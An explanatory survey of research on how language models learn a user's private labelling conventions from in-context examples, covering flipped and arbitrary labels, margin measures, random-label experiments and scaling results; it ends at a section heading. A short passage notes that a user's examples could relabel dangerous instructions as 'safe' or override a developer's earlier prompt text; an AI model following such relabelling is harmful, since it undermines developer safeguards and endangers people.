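# How language models learn a user's private labelling conventions within one conversation

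## Background: labels, examples and a user's own rules

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples or statements in its prompt, the text it receives as input, without any change to the model itself. A model may learn a user's private labelling convention this way. A *convention* is a user's own rule for which inputs get which label. Someone who sorts messages, files or posts may use labels that mean nothing to anyone else, or that mean the opposite of what the words ordinarily mean.

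People form such conventions with each other. *From partners to populations* (2021), a modelling study of how speakers coordinate, describes "ad hoc" conventions that are arbitrary but stable between two partners. They arise where the common language lacks a distinction that the situation requires. Many never spread, and speakers have to negotiate them again with the next partner. A chat assistant at the start of a conversation is in roughly the same position as that next partner.

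Software has begun to encourage the same behaviour. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026) describes an AI inbox that users customise by talking to it. One feature marks messages "Reply Priority" or "No Reply Needed", and another separates mail for doctoral students from a broader university category. Part of the motive is that a platform's own sorting has to serve everyone. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) point out that centralised systems fail to fit individual users' varied preferences. They compare three ways for people to build a personal classifier: labelling examples, writing rules and prompting a language model. The inbox labels are in plain English, but users can also choose labels that aren't, and those labels cause problems.

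### What a language model computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In one of the book's examples, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To produce text, a program picks one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probabilities depend on numbers called weights, and a model can have billions of them or more. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next token in a very large body of text.

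A language model answers a question by predicting the next token. If a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. To sort a message in the same way, a researcher ends the prompt with the message and the word "Label:", then compares the probabilities of the candidate labels as the next token.

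*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) briefly describes how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. The model has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state for every token of the prompt. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. The answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. In a chat, software writes the conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers where each turn begins and ends. The model's information about a user's convention is therefore all in the earlier tokens of that sequence. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation starts without the convention unless its text includes the convention again.

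*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and made in-context learning a standard object of study. A *demonstration* is an example in the prompt, consisting of an input and its label. Brown and colleagues distinguish few-shot prompts, which hold as many demonstrations as fit (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3), from one-shot prompts with a single demonstration and zero-shot prompts with only an instruction. They contrast these with fine-tuning, which changes the weights and typically needs thousands of labelled examples or more. In a footnote, they say their terms leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. That question matters a good deal for private labels, because a user's own conventions are unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

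### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A *base model* has been trained only to predict text, as described above. If its prompt is a list of labelled messages, it tends to add more of them, because that is the likely next text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, states that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

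An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. In the usual process, as Laubrock describes it, the model first learns to imitate example dialogues, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Later stages optimise it for the preferences of people or other AI systems, for instance by training it to favour the better of two candidate answers.

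The Allen Institute for AI has publicly documented the whole sequence for its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then trained to handle long texts. The team turned this base model into an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Because the team also released the intermediate models, other researchers can test the same model before and after each stage.

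The difference between base and instruction-tuned models matters here because the further training could plausibly make a model more likely to adopt a particular user's conventions, or more likely to keep to the ordinary use of words. It also affects how well findings carry over from one kind of model to the other. Most users talk to instruction-tuned models, but some of the closest work on mechanism, such as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), deals mainly with base models.

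### One inbox, three sets of labels

Take a user who sorts incoming messages into those to answer today and those that can wait. An ordinary English speaker who had to call one group "hot" and the other "cold" would call the urgent ones hot. This user does the opposite, perhaps because an unanswered message, like a dinner, goes cold. Another user makes the same division but calls the groups "kip" and "dov". The messages and the division do not change from one column to the next in this table, only the labels:

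| Message | When the user answers | Default labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plumber needs a yes by five o'clock | today | hot | cold | kip |
| Photos from the lake, for when you have time | can wait | cold | hot | dov |
| Your booking lapses tonight unless you confirm | today | hot | cold | kip |
| Minutes of last month's meeting attached | can wait | cold | hot | dov |

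Each row, paired with one of its labels, is a demonstration. If the next message asks the user to sign a lease before the office closes, the right label is "hot" under the first convention, "cold" under the second and "kip" under the third.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) used three kinds of label in the experiments in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. *Default labels* carry their ordinary meaning, and for judging the tone of a text these were "positive" and "negative". *Flipped labels* are the same words swapped, so a positive text is labelled "negative" and a negative text "positive". *Arbitrary labels* have no meaning for the task, and here they were "foo" and "bar".

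The settings differ in how the convention relates to the model's *prior*, the label it would favour from its training alone. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) call this the pre-training preference in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. With default labels, the prior and the convention agree, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the demonstrations had any effect. With "kip" and "dov", the prior should not help, so the model can learn what each label stands for only from the prompt. With flipped labels, the prior and the convention conflict. Answering "cold" for the lease is then an *override*, an answer that follows the demonstrated convention against the prior.

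Researchers can check whether made-up labels are neutral by swapping them. Kossen and colleagues use the letters A and B as arbitrary labels and run the test twice, with A for one group and then for the other. If the model favoured one pairing of letters and groups, it would learn that pairing more easily. The same check on the inbox would swap "kip" and "dov".

An override also applies only in some contexts. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) studies prompts that give a familiar word a temporary meaning, such as a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest". The model should use the new meaning where the definition applies and the old one everywhere else. Likewise, a user who files urgent mail under "cold" may ask a few lines later whether it will be cold tomorrow, meaning the weather.

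### From a margin to a probability

A count of right answers is a blunt measure, because a model can shift a long way towards a convention without yet changing its answer. Many studies therefore also look at the probabilities behind the answer. The *margin* is the log-probability of the label that the convention calls for minus the log-probability of the other label. For an urgent message under the flipped convention it is

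m = ln P("cold") − ln P("hot").

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. A positive margin favours the convention, a negative margin goes against it, and zero is a tie.

Suppose the model puts 0.37 on "cold" and 0.05 on "hot", with the remaining 0.58 spread over all the other tokens it might have produced. The ratio of the two labels is 7.4, and its natural logarithm is 2.0. So a margin of 2 nats favours the convention's label by about 7 to 1, as Gao and Gao also put it. To turn this into a probability one sets the other tokens aside and rescales the two labels so that they add up to one, which is how Kossen and colleagues treat the labels of a task. The result is

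p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

or 0.88 for a margin of 2. A margin of 0 gives 0.50 and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. Labels that run to more than one token need a further choice. Gao and Gao score the whole label, while Kossen and colleagues use only its first token, on the assumption that the rest follows almost automatically.

The margin also puts the prior and the demonstrations on one scale. Imagine that, with no demonstrations, a model has a margin of −3 for "cold" on an urgent message, which is about 20 to 1 in favour of "hot". Some demonstrations then raise the margin to −1. The model still answers "hot", and a tally of right answers records no change, though the prompt has moved the margin by 2 nats. With "kip" and "dov", where the starting point should be near zero, the same shift would be enough for a probability of 0.88 on the right label. (These figures are invented, and nothing guarantees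 that the same demonstrations shift every kind of label equally.)

Studies score flipped labels in opposite ways, so their accuracy figures need careful reading. Wei and colleagues flip the labels in the demonstrations but score answers against the original labels. A model that perfectly follows the flipped convention therefore scores 0%, and a score well below 50% on a two-label task indicates override. Kossen and colleagues score answers against the flipped labels, so a high score indicates override. Wei and colleagues also vary the share of demonstrations they flip. When they flip half of them in a two-label task, the labels are effectively random and the prompt contains no convention to follow.

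### Why study a person through labels

Users' preferences for an assistant's responses mostly concern tone, length, emphasis and judgement, which can't be checked against a single correct answer. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, explain that in the case of writing style, users rarely state their preferences in full, and a language model used as a judge may reward generally good writing whether or not it suits the user. A sorting rule avoids this problem because, once the researcher has fixed the rule, every new message has one correct label and scoring doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

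Researchers can also vary how much the labels conflict with the model's prior while keeping the messages the same. Default labels don't conflict with it, arbitrary labels are neutral, and flipped labels contradict it directly. With real preferences, it is seldom this easy to tell whether a model learned them from the user or already assumed them. An assistant that writes short replies for a busy executive may have learned to do so from that person's past requests, or it may have applied a stereotype about executives.

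Spohn and colleagues deal with stereotypes by randomizing the link between users' traits and their preferences. Their simulated users have traits, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden table *C* turns each user's traits *a* into preferences *p* = *Ca* about replies, such as a liking for persuasive ones. A reply's reward is the sum, over all the stylistic qualities, of how strongly the reply shows each quality times how much the user wants it. The entries of *C* average zero across draws, and the draw is independent of the users and their prompts. A system that ignores the user's history is therefore as likely to meet a user who wants a given quality as one who wants to avoid it, and its expected reward is exactly zero, however biased the judge. In the inbox example, if a coin toss decides for each user whether urgent messages are "hot" or "cold", a model that ignores the demonstrations will be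 right half the time on average, and any accuracy reliably above that has to come from the user's own examples.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the flipping method to recorded preferences. It tests personalised reward models, which score how much a given user would like a reply. The prompt contains pairs of replies from that user's history, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The researchers swap the two marks, leave the text of the replies unchanged, and count how many of the model's initially correct predictions change. Reversed marks describe someone with the opposite taste, so a model that follows the user's preferences should change its predictions. These labels represent preferences imperfectly, because preferences are rarely binary.

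### Whether a model can, and whether it should

Whether a model can adopt a convention is a separate question from whether it should. The margin and the override rate are ways to measure whether it can. The second question depends on what the label is for and who relies on it, so the answer can't be determined from the margin.

Following a user's private labels is usually helpful when nobody else reads them. If a user files urgent email under "cold" and the rest under "hot", a model that used the ordinary meanings would put urgent mail in the wrong pile. Following the user's labels can cause problems once a colleague takes over the inbox and reads "hot" in the usual way, or once a program deletes everything labelled "hot" after a week. Some conventions are harmful in themselves, as when a user's examples label dangerous instructions "safe". A model that continued that pattern would score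 perfectly on a test of whether examples can override a label's ordinary meaning.

The same tension matters to developers, who sometimes steer a model with text in its prompt instead of retraining it. Kossen and colleagues point out that the result depends on how the prompt trades off against preferences from pretraining, and on how different parts of the prompt compete. If examples in a prompt can move a model away from its training, a user's later examples may also move it away from what the developer wrote earlier in the prompt.

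## Whether models learn the labels or only recognise the task

A model can use its prior to sort messages correctly under default labels, but to apply a private convention, it must use the way the demonstrations pair messages with labels.

### The random-label experiment

Early evidence suggested that models make little use of the link between inputs and labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of prompt: one with 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, one with 16 demonstrations whose labels were drawn at random from the task's possible answers, and one with no demonstrations. The team tested six models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3, on 26 datasets for tasks including sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and question answering. They ran each model with both a "direct" method, which uses the probability of each label given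 the input, and a "channel" method, which uses the probability of the input given each label.

Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Demonstrations with correct labels were clearly better than none, so their benefit didn't depend much on the labels being right. Labels that were all wrong were also tested with two models on both types of task, and in three of the four combinations they preserved at least 92% of the benefit of having demonstrations. The exception was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, which lost nearly 10 points on classification.

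Other changes lowered accuracy more. When the team replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences from another corpus, accuracy usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the task's labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels performed about as poorly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how to format an answer. They attributed the link between inputs and labels to pretraining.

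Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition, as they acknowledge. If learning a task means capturing the link between inputs and labels, their results suggest that models "do not learn new tasks at test time". If it includes adapting to the inputs, labels and format, models do learn. They also conclude that in-context learning may not work when the model hasn't already captured the link, which would be a problem for anyone with private labels.

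The experiment doesn't establish this, however. A prompt with random labels contains no link between inputs and labels to learn, so a model sensibly falls back on its prior. The experiment shows that models can do familiar tasks without such a link, but they might still learn one when they need it. The test with random English words doesn't show whether they can, because the team also assigned those words to inputs at random.

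Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over many datasets hid large differences. They varied the percentage of correct labels, *s*, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy *y*:

y = β₀ + β₁s.

The slope β₁ measures how sensitive the model is to the labels. It averaged 0.309 across 17 classification datasets in the main set-up, so performance fell by about 31 points when the labels went from all correct to all wrong. Slopes for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest was for hate speech detection, where the performance gap between correct and wrong labels reached 80 points for GPT-J.

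A second measure takes the gain from having correct rather than random labels and divides it by the whole gain from having demonstrations. Suppose that accuracy is 50% with no demonstrations, 70% with random labels and 80% with correct ones. Correct labels then account for 10 of the 30 points gained, or a third. (These figures are invented.)

Yoo and colleagues also found that the channel method, which Min and colleagues had used for their main comparison, makes models less sensitive to labels. The datasets with the lowest sensitivity tended to be ones where models did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much.

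### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two things a model might be doing. *Task recognition* means using demonstrations only to identify a task the model already knows. *Task learning* means taking a new link between inputs and labels from the demonstrations themselves. If a model only recognises tasks, it doesn't matter which label stands beside which input:

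p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

Here x is the new input, y is its label, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and labels of the demonstrations. The right-hand side does not include which label belongs to which input, so shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change the model's prediction.

Pan and colleagues tested task recognition with random labels and task learning with arbitrary ones, such as numbers or letters. They also removed any description of the task from the arbitrary-label prompts. They randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt, because they found that models tended to associate even a symbol like "0" with "negative".

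The two abilities scaled differently across 16 datasets and three model families. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts gained demonstrations, while accuracy with arbitrary labels rose steeply with both. With random labels, even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat guessing by around 10 points after eight demonstrations. Small models mostly did worse with arbitrary labels than with random ones, but the largest models did much better with arbitrary labels when given 32 demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations of arbitrary labels, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model matched their accuracy with correct default labels.

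This explains much of the earlier result. Five of the six models that Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights or fewer, and at that size a model's performance comes mostly from recognising the task.

The distinction between learning labels and recognising a task is blurry. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may handle arbitrary labels by mapping the pattern back to concepts from pretraining, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition. In the inbox example, a model already has some notion of urgency and needs to learn only that "kip" goes with the urgent messages. That would be enough for the user, though it may be a modest kind of learning.

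A common theory of in-context learning treats the model as doing Bayesian inference, with the demonstrations as evidence about which of the tasks from pretraining produced the prompt. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that such a process can't directly select a task that had zero probability in pretraining, but that a model may still perform it by combining tasks that did have some. A private convention might work this way, since sorting by urgency and reusing a label that appeared beside similar items are both familiar tasks, even if nobody has ever combined them with the word "kip".

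### Probabilities at every number of demonstrations

Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label test and looked at probabilities as well as answers. They also measured performance at every number of demonstrations, from none to as many as the prompt could hold. A single run through a long prompt gives this whole learning curve, because a language model predicts the next token at every position in its input. The prediction just before the first label uses no demonstrations, the one just before the second label uses one, and so on. The team averaged the curves over 500 random sets of demonstrations.

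When a model could do a task at all, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the log probability of the right label fell by an average of 0.51 nats on movie reviews and 0.80 nats on news topics, which is equivalent to dividing the probability by about 1.7 and 2.2. This model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Smaller models showed little difference on four tasks that compare two sentences, but they had trouble doing better than guessing on those tasks even with correct labels.

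The effect of random labels often didn't show up in accuracy. Among the Falcon models, only the 40-billion-weight base model had a sizeable drop in accuracy on movie reviews, although the others' probabilities also got worse. In some cases, probabilities improved for a while despite the random labels, which Kossen and colleagues attribute to task recognition. Even in those cases, the results were much worse than with correct labels.

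They give four reasons why the earlier study missed the effect. It didn't measure probabilities, which change more than accuracy does. It used 16 demonstrations, while the harm from random labels grows as prompts get longer. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models are affected more. On some tasks, its models may already have been close to guessing. The point about prompt length is a little unfair, since Min and colleagues also tried 4 to 32 demonstrations and found that the gap usually stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points. But those tests used two of their smaller models and didn't measure probabilities, so the other three reasons still apply.

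### Who wrote which message

Tests with random labels show whether a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels, but the tasks are still familiar. Kossen and colleagues therefore built a task whose answers couldn't have been in any training data. They took the last 151 messages that two of the paper's authors had sent each other on Slack, a workplace chat service, and asked models which of the two had written each message.

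The researchers removed 42 items that were web addresses, article summaries, missed-call notices or meeting notes. This left 109 messages, 58 from one author and 51 from the other. They cut anything longer than 200 characters, though the median length was only 68. Typical examples are "Would 10.30am on Tuesday work?" and "No problem!" The messages appeared in random order, so a model couldn't use the flow of the conversation. Because the exchange was private, no model could have known these two people's habits from pretraining. The researchers also kept the dataset private, partly so that later models wouldn't train on it.

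Llama 2 models of every size beat guessing, and their accuracy and the probabilities they assigned to the right author improved with more demonstrations. Larger models did better. The small instruction-tuned Falcon model was the only model tested that did not beat guessing. Always naming the more frequent author would be right 53% of the time, so a model could gain little from the proportions alone.

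This is the clearest evidence against the strict reading of Min and colleagues. Models may well have a general idea of how to identify an author, and they have certainly seen differences in punctuation, tone and subject. They still had to learn from the prompt which of these differences separated these two people, and which traits belonged to whom. The dataset is small and covers a single pair of colleagues. It also can't show whether the models picked up style or recurring topics, though either would be enough for a user with a private sorting rule.

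### Arbitrary labels and model size

Studies have given several answers to how large a model must be to learn arbitrary labels. Wei and colleagues found that replacing the default labels with "foo" and "bar" on seven tasks hurt small models much more than large ones. Some tasks seemed to need a very large model. On one of these, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights were near chance with arbitrary labels, while the version with 540 billion was well above it. Two earlier versions of OpenAI's Codex were near chance on both this task and hate speech detection, while a later version scored over 80% on each.

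On easier tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or telling subjective sentences from objective ones, even small models could learn arbitrary labels well enough to beat guessing. So the difficulty depends partly on the distinction the labels mark. A model should learn "kip" more easily as a label for urgent messages than as a label for messages that contradict the previous one.

Kossen and colleagues dispute the stronger claim that small models don't respond to the labels at all, because these models' probabilities do shift. They also found that models learn arbitrary labels more slowly than default ones, and that swapping the two arbitrary labels made little difference.

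More recent small models handle the easy cases quite well. Gao and Gao tested base models with 3 to 4 billion weights, using prompts with six or twelve demonstrations that sorted sentences by sentiment, topic or language. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the margin between the two labels moved by 7.2 nats in Qwen3-4B and by 4.9 in Llama-3.2-3B. If Qwen's shift is symmetrical around zero, the model goes from about 97% for one label to about 97% for the other.

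They also replaced the sentence in a single demonstration and kept its label. A sentence of the opposite class moved the margin by 2.9 nats, while a different sentence of the same class moved it by less than 0.1. The models were therefore using which label was paired with which class of sentence.

### Commercial models

Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, tested arbitrary labels on models that take images as well as text. The demonstrations were photographs from four categories, each with a made-up label in place of its name, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. Four commercial models learned the labels, with accuracies between 0.50 and 0.89 after eight demonstrations: Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four were available by late 2025, so these figures don't describe the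 strongest models of late 2026.

Open models did much worse. Of the eleven that Rostami tested, with 0.5 to 11 billion weights, only two clearly learned the arbitrary labels, both Qwen models with 7 billion weights. One scored 0.32 with no demonstrations and 0.80 with sixteen. A larger model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion weights, stayed near or below chance, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Rostami attributes it to how developers trained the models to treat demonstrations, although the study didn't vary that training directly.

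Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned the arbitrary labels but did badly with the ordinary names of the same categories. Its accuracy with those names fell from 0.88 with no demonstrations to 0.12 with four correct ones, then partly recovered. Rostami suggests that the demonstrations interfered with a strong prior, but correct names agree with the prior, so it isn't clear what the conflict would be. The ordinary-name result also comes from a single run, whereas the arbitrary-label results are averages of three runs with a stricter prompt that asked for one word. It would be unwise to conclude much from the ordinary-name result until it is repeated.

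*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports broadly similar results for commercial models in a related text test. It examined whether models can pick up new meanings from a prompt and then use them in a further task. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models generally did better than open models, especially when the new meanings formed a simple line, but they didn't solve the task completely. The task is harder than attaching a label to a message, so the results don't show how accurately models would apply private labels.

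### When every demonstration has the same label

A user might begin by sorting only the urgent messages, so that every demonstration has the label "kip". Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied prompts like this with six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion weights. In the main task, the model reads a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and has to answer "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", five of the models got at most 1% of the dog descriptions right, and the sixth got 12%. With balanced labels, the six scored between 51% and 86%. Results were similar for other pairs of labels, such as "hot" and "cold".

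In this experiment, a single demonstration with the other label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it was placed immediately before the question, but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

Liu then used a mixture of nonsense labels: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on these words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of possible answers. A user with a private convention largely wants this, since a model that has seen only "kip" and "dov" shouldn't answer "hot". It becomes a problem when the user has a third label they haven't shown yet.

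The list of possible labels is less closed than Liu's conclusion implies. At least a third of the probability went to words outside the five nonsense labels. In a version with four animal names as labels, Liu showed only "cat", "bird" and "fish" in the demonstrations, omitting "dog". Two of the three models tested gave "dog" a probability of 0.35 to 0.41 when it was the right answer, and were correct 44% to 46% of the time. The third was almost never correct. So models can sometimes supply a missing label when the others are ordinary words that suggest it, but a nonsense label like "kip" doesn't suggest "dov".

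Liu also traced the collapse inside Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, using activation patching. This method copies internal states from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. Liu copied the attention output of three layers from a run with balanced labels into a run where every label was "cat". The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced run. Liu reports that this closed 98.4% of the gap, while sets of three layers closed 18% on average.

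Within those layers and one neighbouring layer, four attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) were enough to recover 88%. But switching off the heads that Liu had identified as promoting "cat" most didn't fix the problem, which suggests that other parts of the model can produce the same effect. The corresponding effect was more spread out in Llama-3.2-1B, where Liu needed five layers to recover 89%.

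### Whether this contradicts Bayesian learning

Liu presents these results as inconsistent with the Bayesian theory, but acknowledges that identical labels are also good evidence that the answer is always the same.

A model might infer either of two rules, "name the animal" or "always answer cat". In an invented example, four of the eight descriptions fit a cat and four fit a dog, 5% of labels are mistakes under either rule, and "name the animal" starts out 1,000 times more probable. If every label is "cat", each dog description favours "always answer cat" by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. The four together favour it by 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1. After allowing for the starting odds, "always answer cat" is ahead by about 130 to 1.

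If one of those four labels is changed to "dog", three descriptions still favour the constant rule but one counts against it, so together they favour it by 19³ ÷ 19, or 361 to 1. That one change reverses the result, putting naming the animal ahead by nearly 3 to 1. Liu found a similarly sharp change in Qwen3-8B, which was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels and never with eight. Such a sharp change is therefore compatible with ordinary Bayesian updating.

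Liu's main argument is that the nonsense labels match no coherent task, so a Bayesian learner should ignore them and go back to answering "dog". But such a learner can be unsure which nonsense word comes next and still be confident that it will be a nonsense word. All eight answers were nonsense words rather than animal names.

Liu also argues that the model can't be doing a Bayesian calculation, because its middle layers encode the right animal before later layers override it. This isn't convincing either, because the Bayesian theory concerns how the final answer depends on the prompt and specifies little about the steps in between. A model that correctly labels an urgent message "kip" also has to work out that the message is urgent before it produces a different word.

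The effect of position is a better reason to doubt the theory, at least in its simplest form. A learner that gave all eight demonstrations equal weight would respond to the corrective one in the same way wherever it appeared. In these models, the corrective demonstration had no effect on the answers when it was at the start, but the answers followed it completely when it was at the end. A Bayesian learner would also favour recent examples if it assumed that rules change over time, but this adds an assumption to the theory.

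### Copying and solving during pretraining

The calculation also depends on some descriptions not matching their labels. If all eight described cats, both rules would fit perfectly, and the answer would depend on which rule the model was already more likely to follow. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that this tendency can change abruptly during training.

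In one test, every demonstration is a correctly solved equation whose answer is 83, but the next equation has a different answer. In another, the correct answers run 1, 2, 3, and the next question is 68 − 60, so a model answers 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the subtraction. On the second test, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

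Ordinary training noise doesn't seem to explain the swings, since scores on common benchmarks stayed steady over the same period and one further training step barely changed the model's probabilities. Averaging the weights of five saved versions of the model reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues think that circuits for copying and for solving compete for limited capacity, and that the latest stretch of training data may determine which dominates. Larger models solved the task more often, but they too could suddenly go back to copying.

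An earlier study, *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), also reported this sort of competition. It tracked several models through pretraining, using accuracy with random labels to measure task recognition and accuracy with arbitrary labels to measure task learning. One often rose while the other fell, in some models more than half the time. This is weaker evidence than the swings in Olmo 3, because two unrelated scores that fluctuate would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Models with more intense competition tended to finish with poorer in-context learning (a correlation of −0.59), and larger models generally had less competition.

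Wen and colleagues found that the same saved version of a model could copy on one dataset and solve the task on another. A model that learns one user's labels may therefore rely on a superficial pattern with the next user's.

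## When the convention contradicts what the words mean

When a user calls urgent messages "cold", a model has to learn what the label stands for, as it would with a new label like "kip", and also go against its prior, which favours "hot". Researchers test this with flipped labels.

Wei and colleagues score answers against the ordinary labels, so override on a two-label task means a score below 50%. Kossen and colleagues score answers against the flipped labels, as does *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), so override in those papers means a score above 50%. If every answer is one of the two labels, the two scores add up to 100%. A model that follows the flipped convention perfectly will still misjudge some texts, so a model that gets 80% right with ordinary labels can be expected to get at most about 80% right with flipped ones.

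### Flipped labels and model size

Wei and colleagues put 16 demonstrations of each class in the prompt and flipped a growing share of the labels. They used six tasks, including sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Each task had 100 test inputs, each with a different set of demonstrations.

The largest reported change was in text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Its average accuracy on the ordinary labels fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped, so it followed the flipped convention about 77.5% of the time. Google's PaLM base models fell as low as 31%. Small models changed much less and often stayed at or above 50% even when every demonstration contradicted the ordinary labels. The GPT-3 base models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell only to the level of guessing, which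 Wei and colleagues describe as being able to remove priors but not override them.

"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" concludes that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale, although larger models presumably have stronger priors. The best support comes from the PaLM models, which had the same training data and procedure and differed only in size. The OpenAI results are harder to interpret. The sizes of the InstructGPT models aren't public, and text-davinci-002 had further training that GPT-3 lacked, so its result may not be due to size. GPT-3's 175 billion weights weren't enough by themselves to override a prior.

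An average near 50% can also hide large differences between tasks. Suppose that a model can only guess on three tasks, whatever the labels, and falls from 90% to 40% on three others. Its average falls from 70% to 45%, which looks like a model that has barely moved past guessing, although on half the tasks it now follows the flipped labels more often than not. (These figures are invented.)

### Smaller models also respond

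Kossen and colleagues tested flipped labels on Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold. Even the smaller models learned the flipped labels well enough to beat guessing on tasks they could do with default labels. They learned flipped labels more slowly than arbitrary ones.

But the models remained less certain with flipped labels. The researchers measured this with entropy, which for label probabilities pᵢ is

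H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

With two labels, the entropy of a model's prediction ranges from 0 when the model is certain to 0.69 nats when it is evenly split. A model that puts 0.95 on the right label has an entropy of 0.20, and one that puts 0.80 on it has an entropy of 0.50. Both models choose the right label, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

On movie reviews, flipping the labels raised entropy by 0.52 nats for the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.17 for the largest, and the other models fell within that range. On news topics, where four labels allow a maximum entropy of 1.39 nats, the increase was greater for the largest Llama 2 model (1.00) than for the smallest (0.75). Larger models therefore didn't consistently come closer to treating flipped labels like default ones.

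The gap also stopped closing as the prompts got longer. Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can't fully overcome preferences from pretraining. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the models they tested limited how long the prompts could be, and later models can take many more examples. The model's lower certainty may not matter to a user when a message is clearly urgent, but it matters more for borderline messages, where a small change in the margin between labels can change the result.

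Other tests suggest that flipped labels are comparatively hard to learn. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more demonstrations to follow flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used the task of judging whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "Yes" and "No" were swapped, demonstrations alone worked badly, and methods that also changed the model's weights did significantly better.

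Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven small models, each with about 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Some were transformers, the attention-based design behind most language models, and others were state-space models or hybrids of the two. They flipped the labels in both the demonstrations and the test answers. With up to 32 demonstrations, all seven models did better than with none.

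They take this as evidence that all the models can learn the new associations. It is weaker evidence that the models override their priors, because a model with a strong prior starts well below 50% agreement with flipped labels. If demonstrations raise its agreement from 20% to 45%, it still follows its prior more often than the user's labels.

### The ordinary meaning can persist behind a right answer

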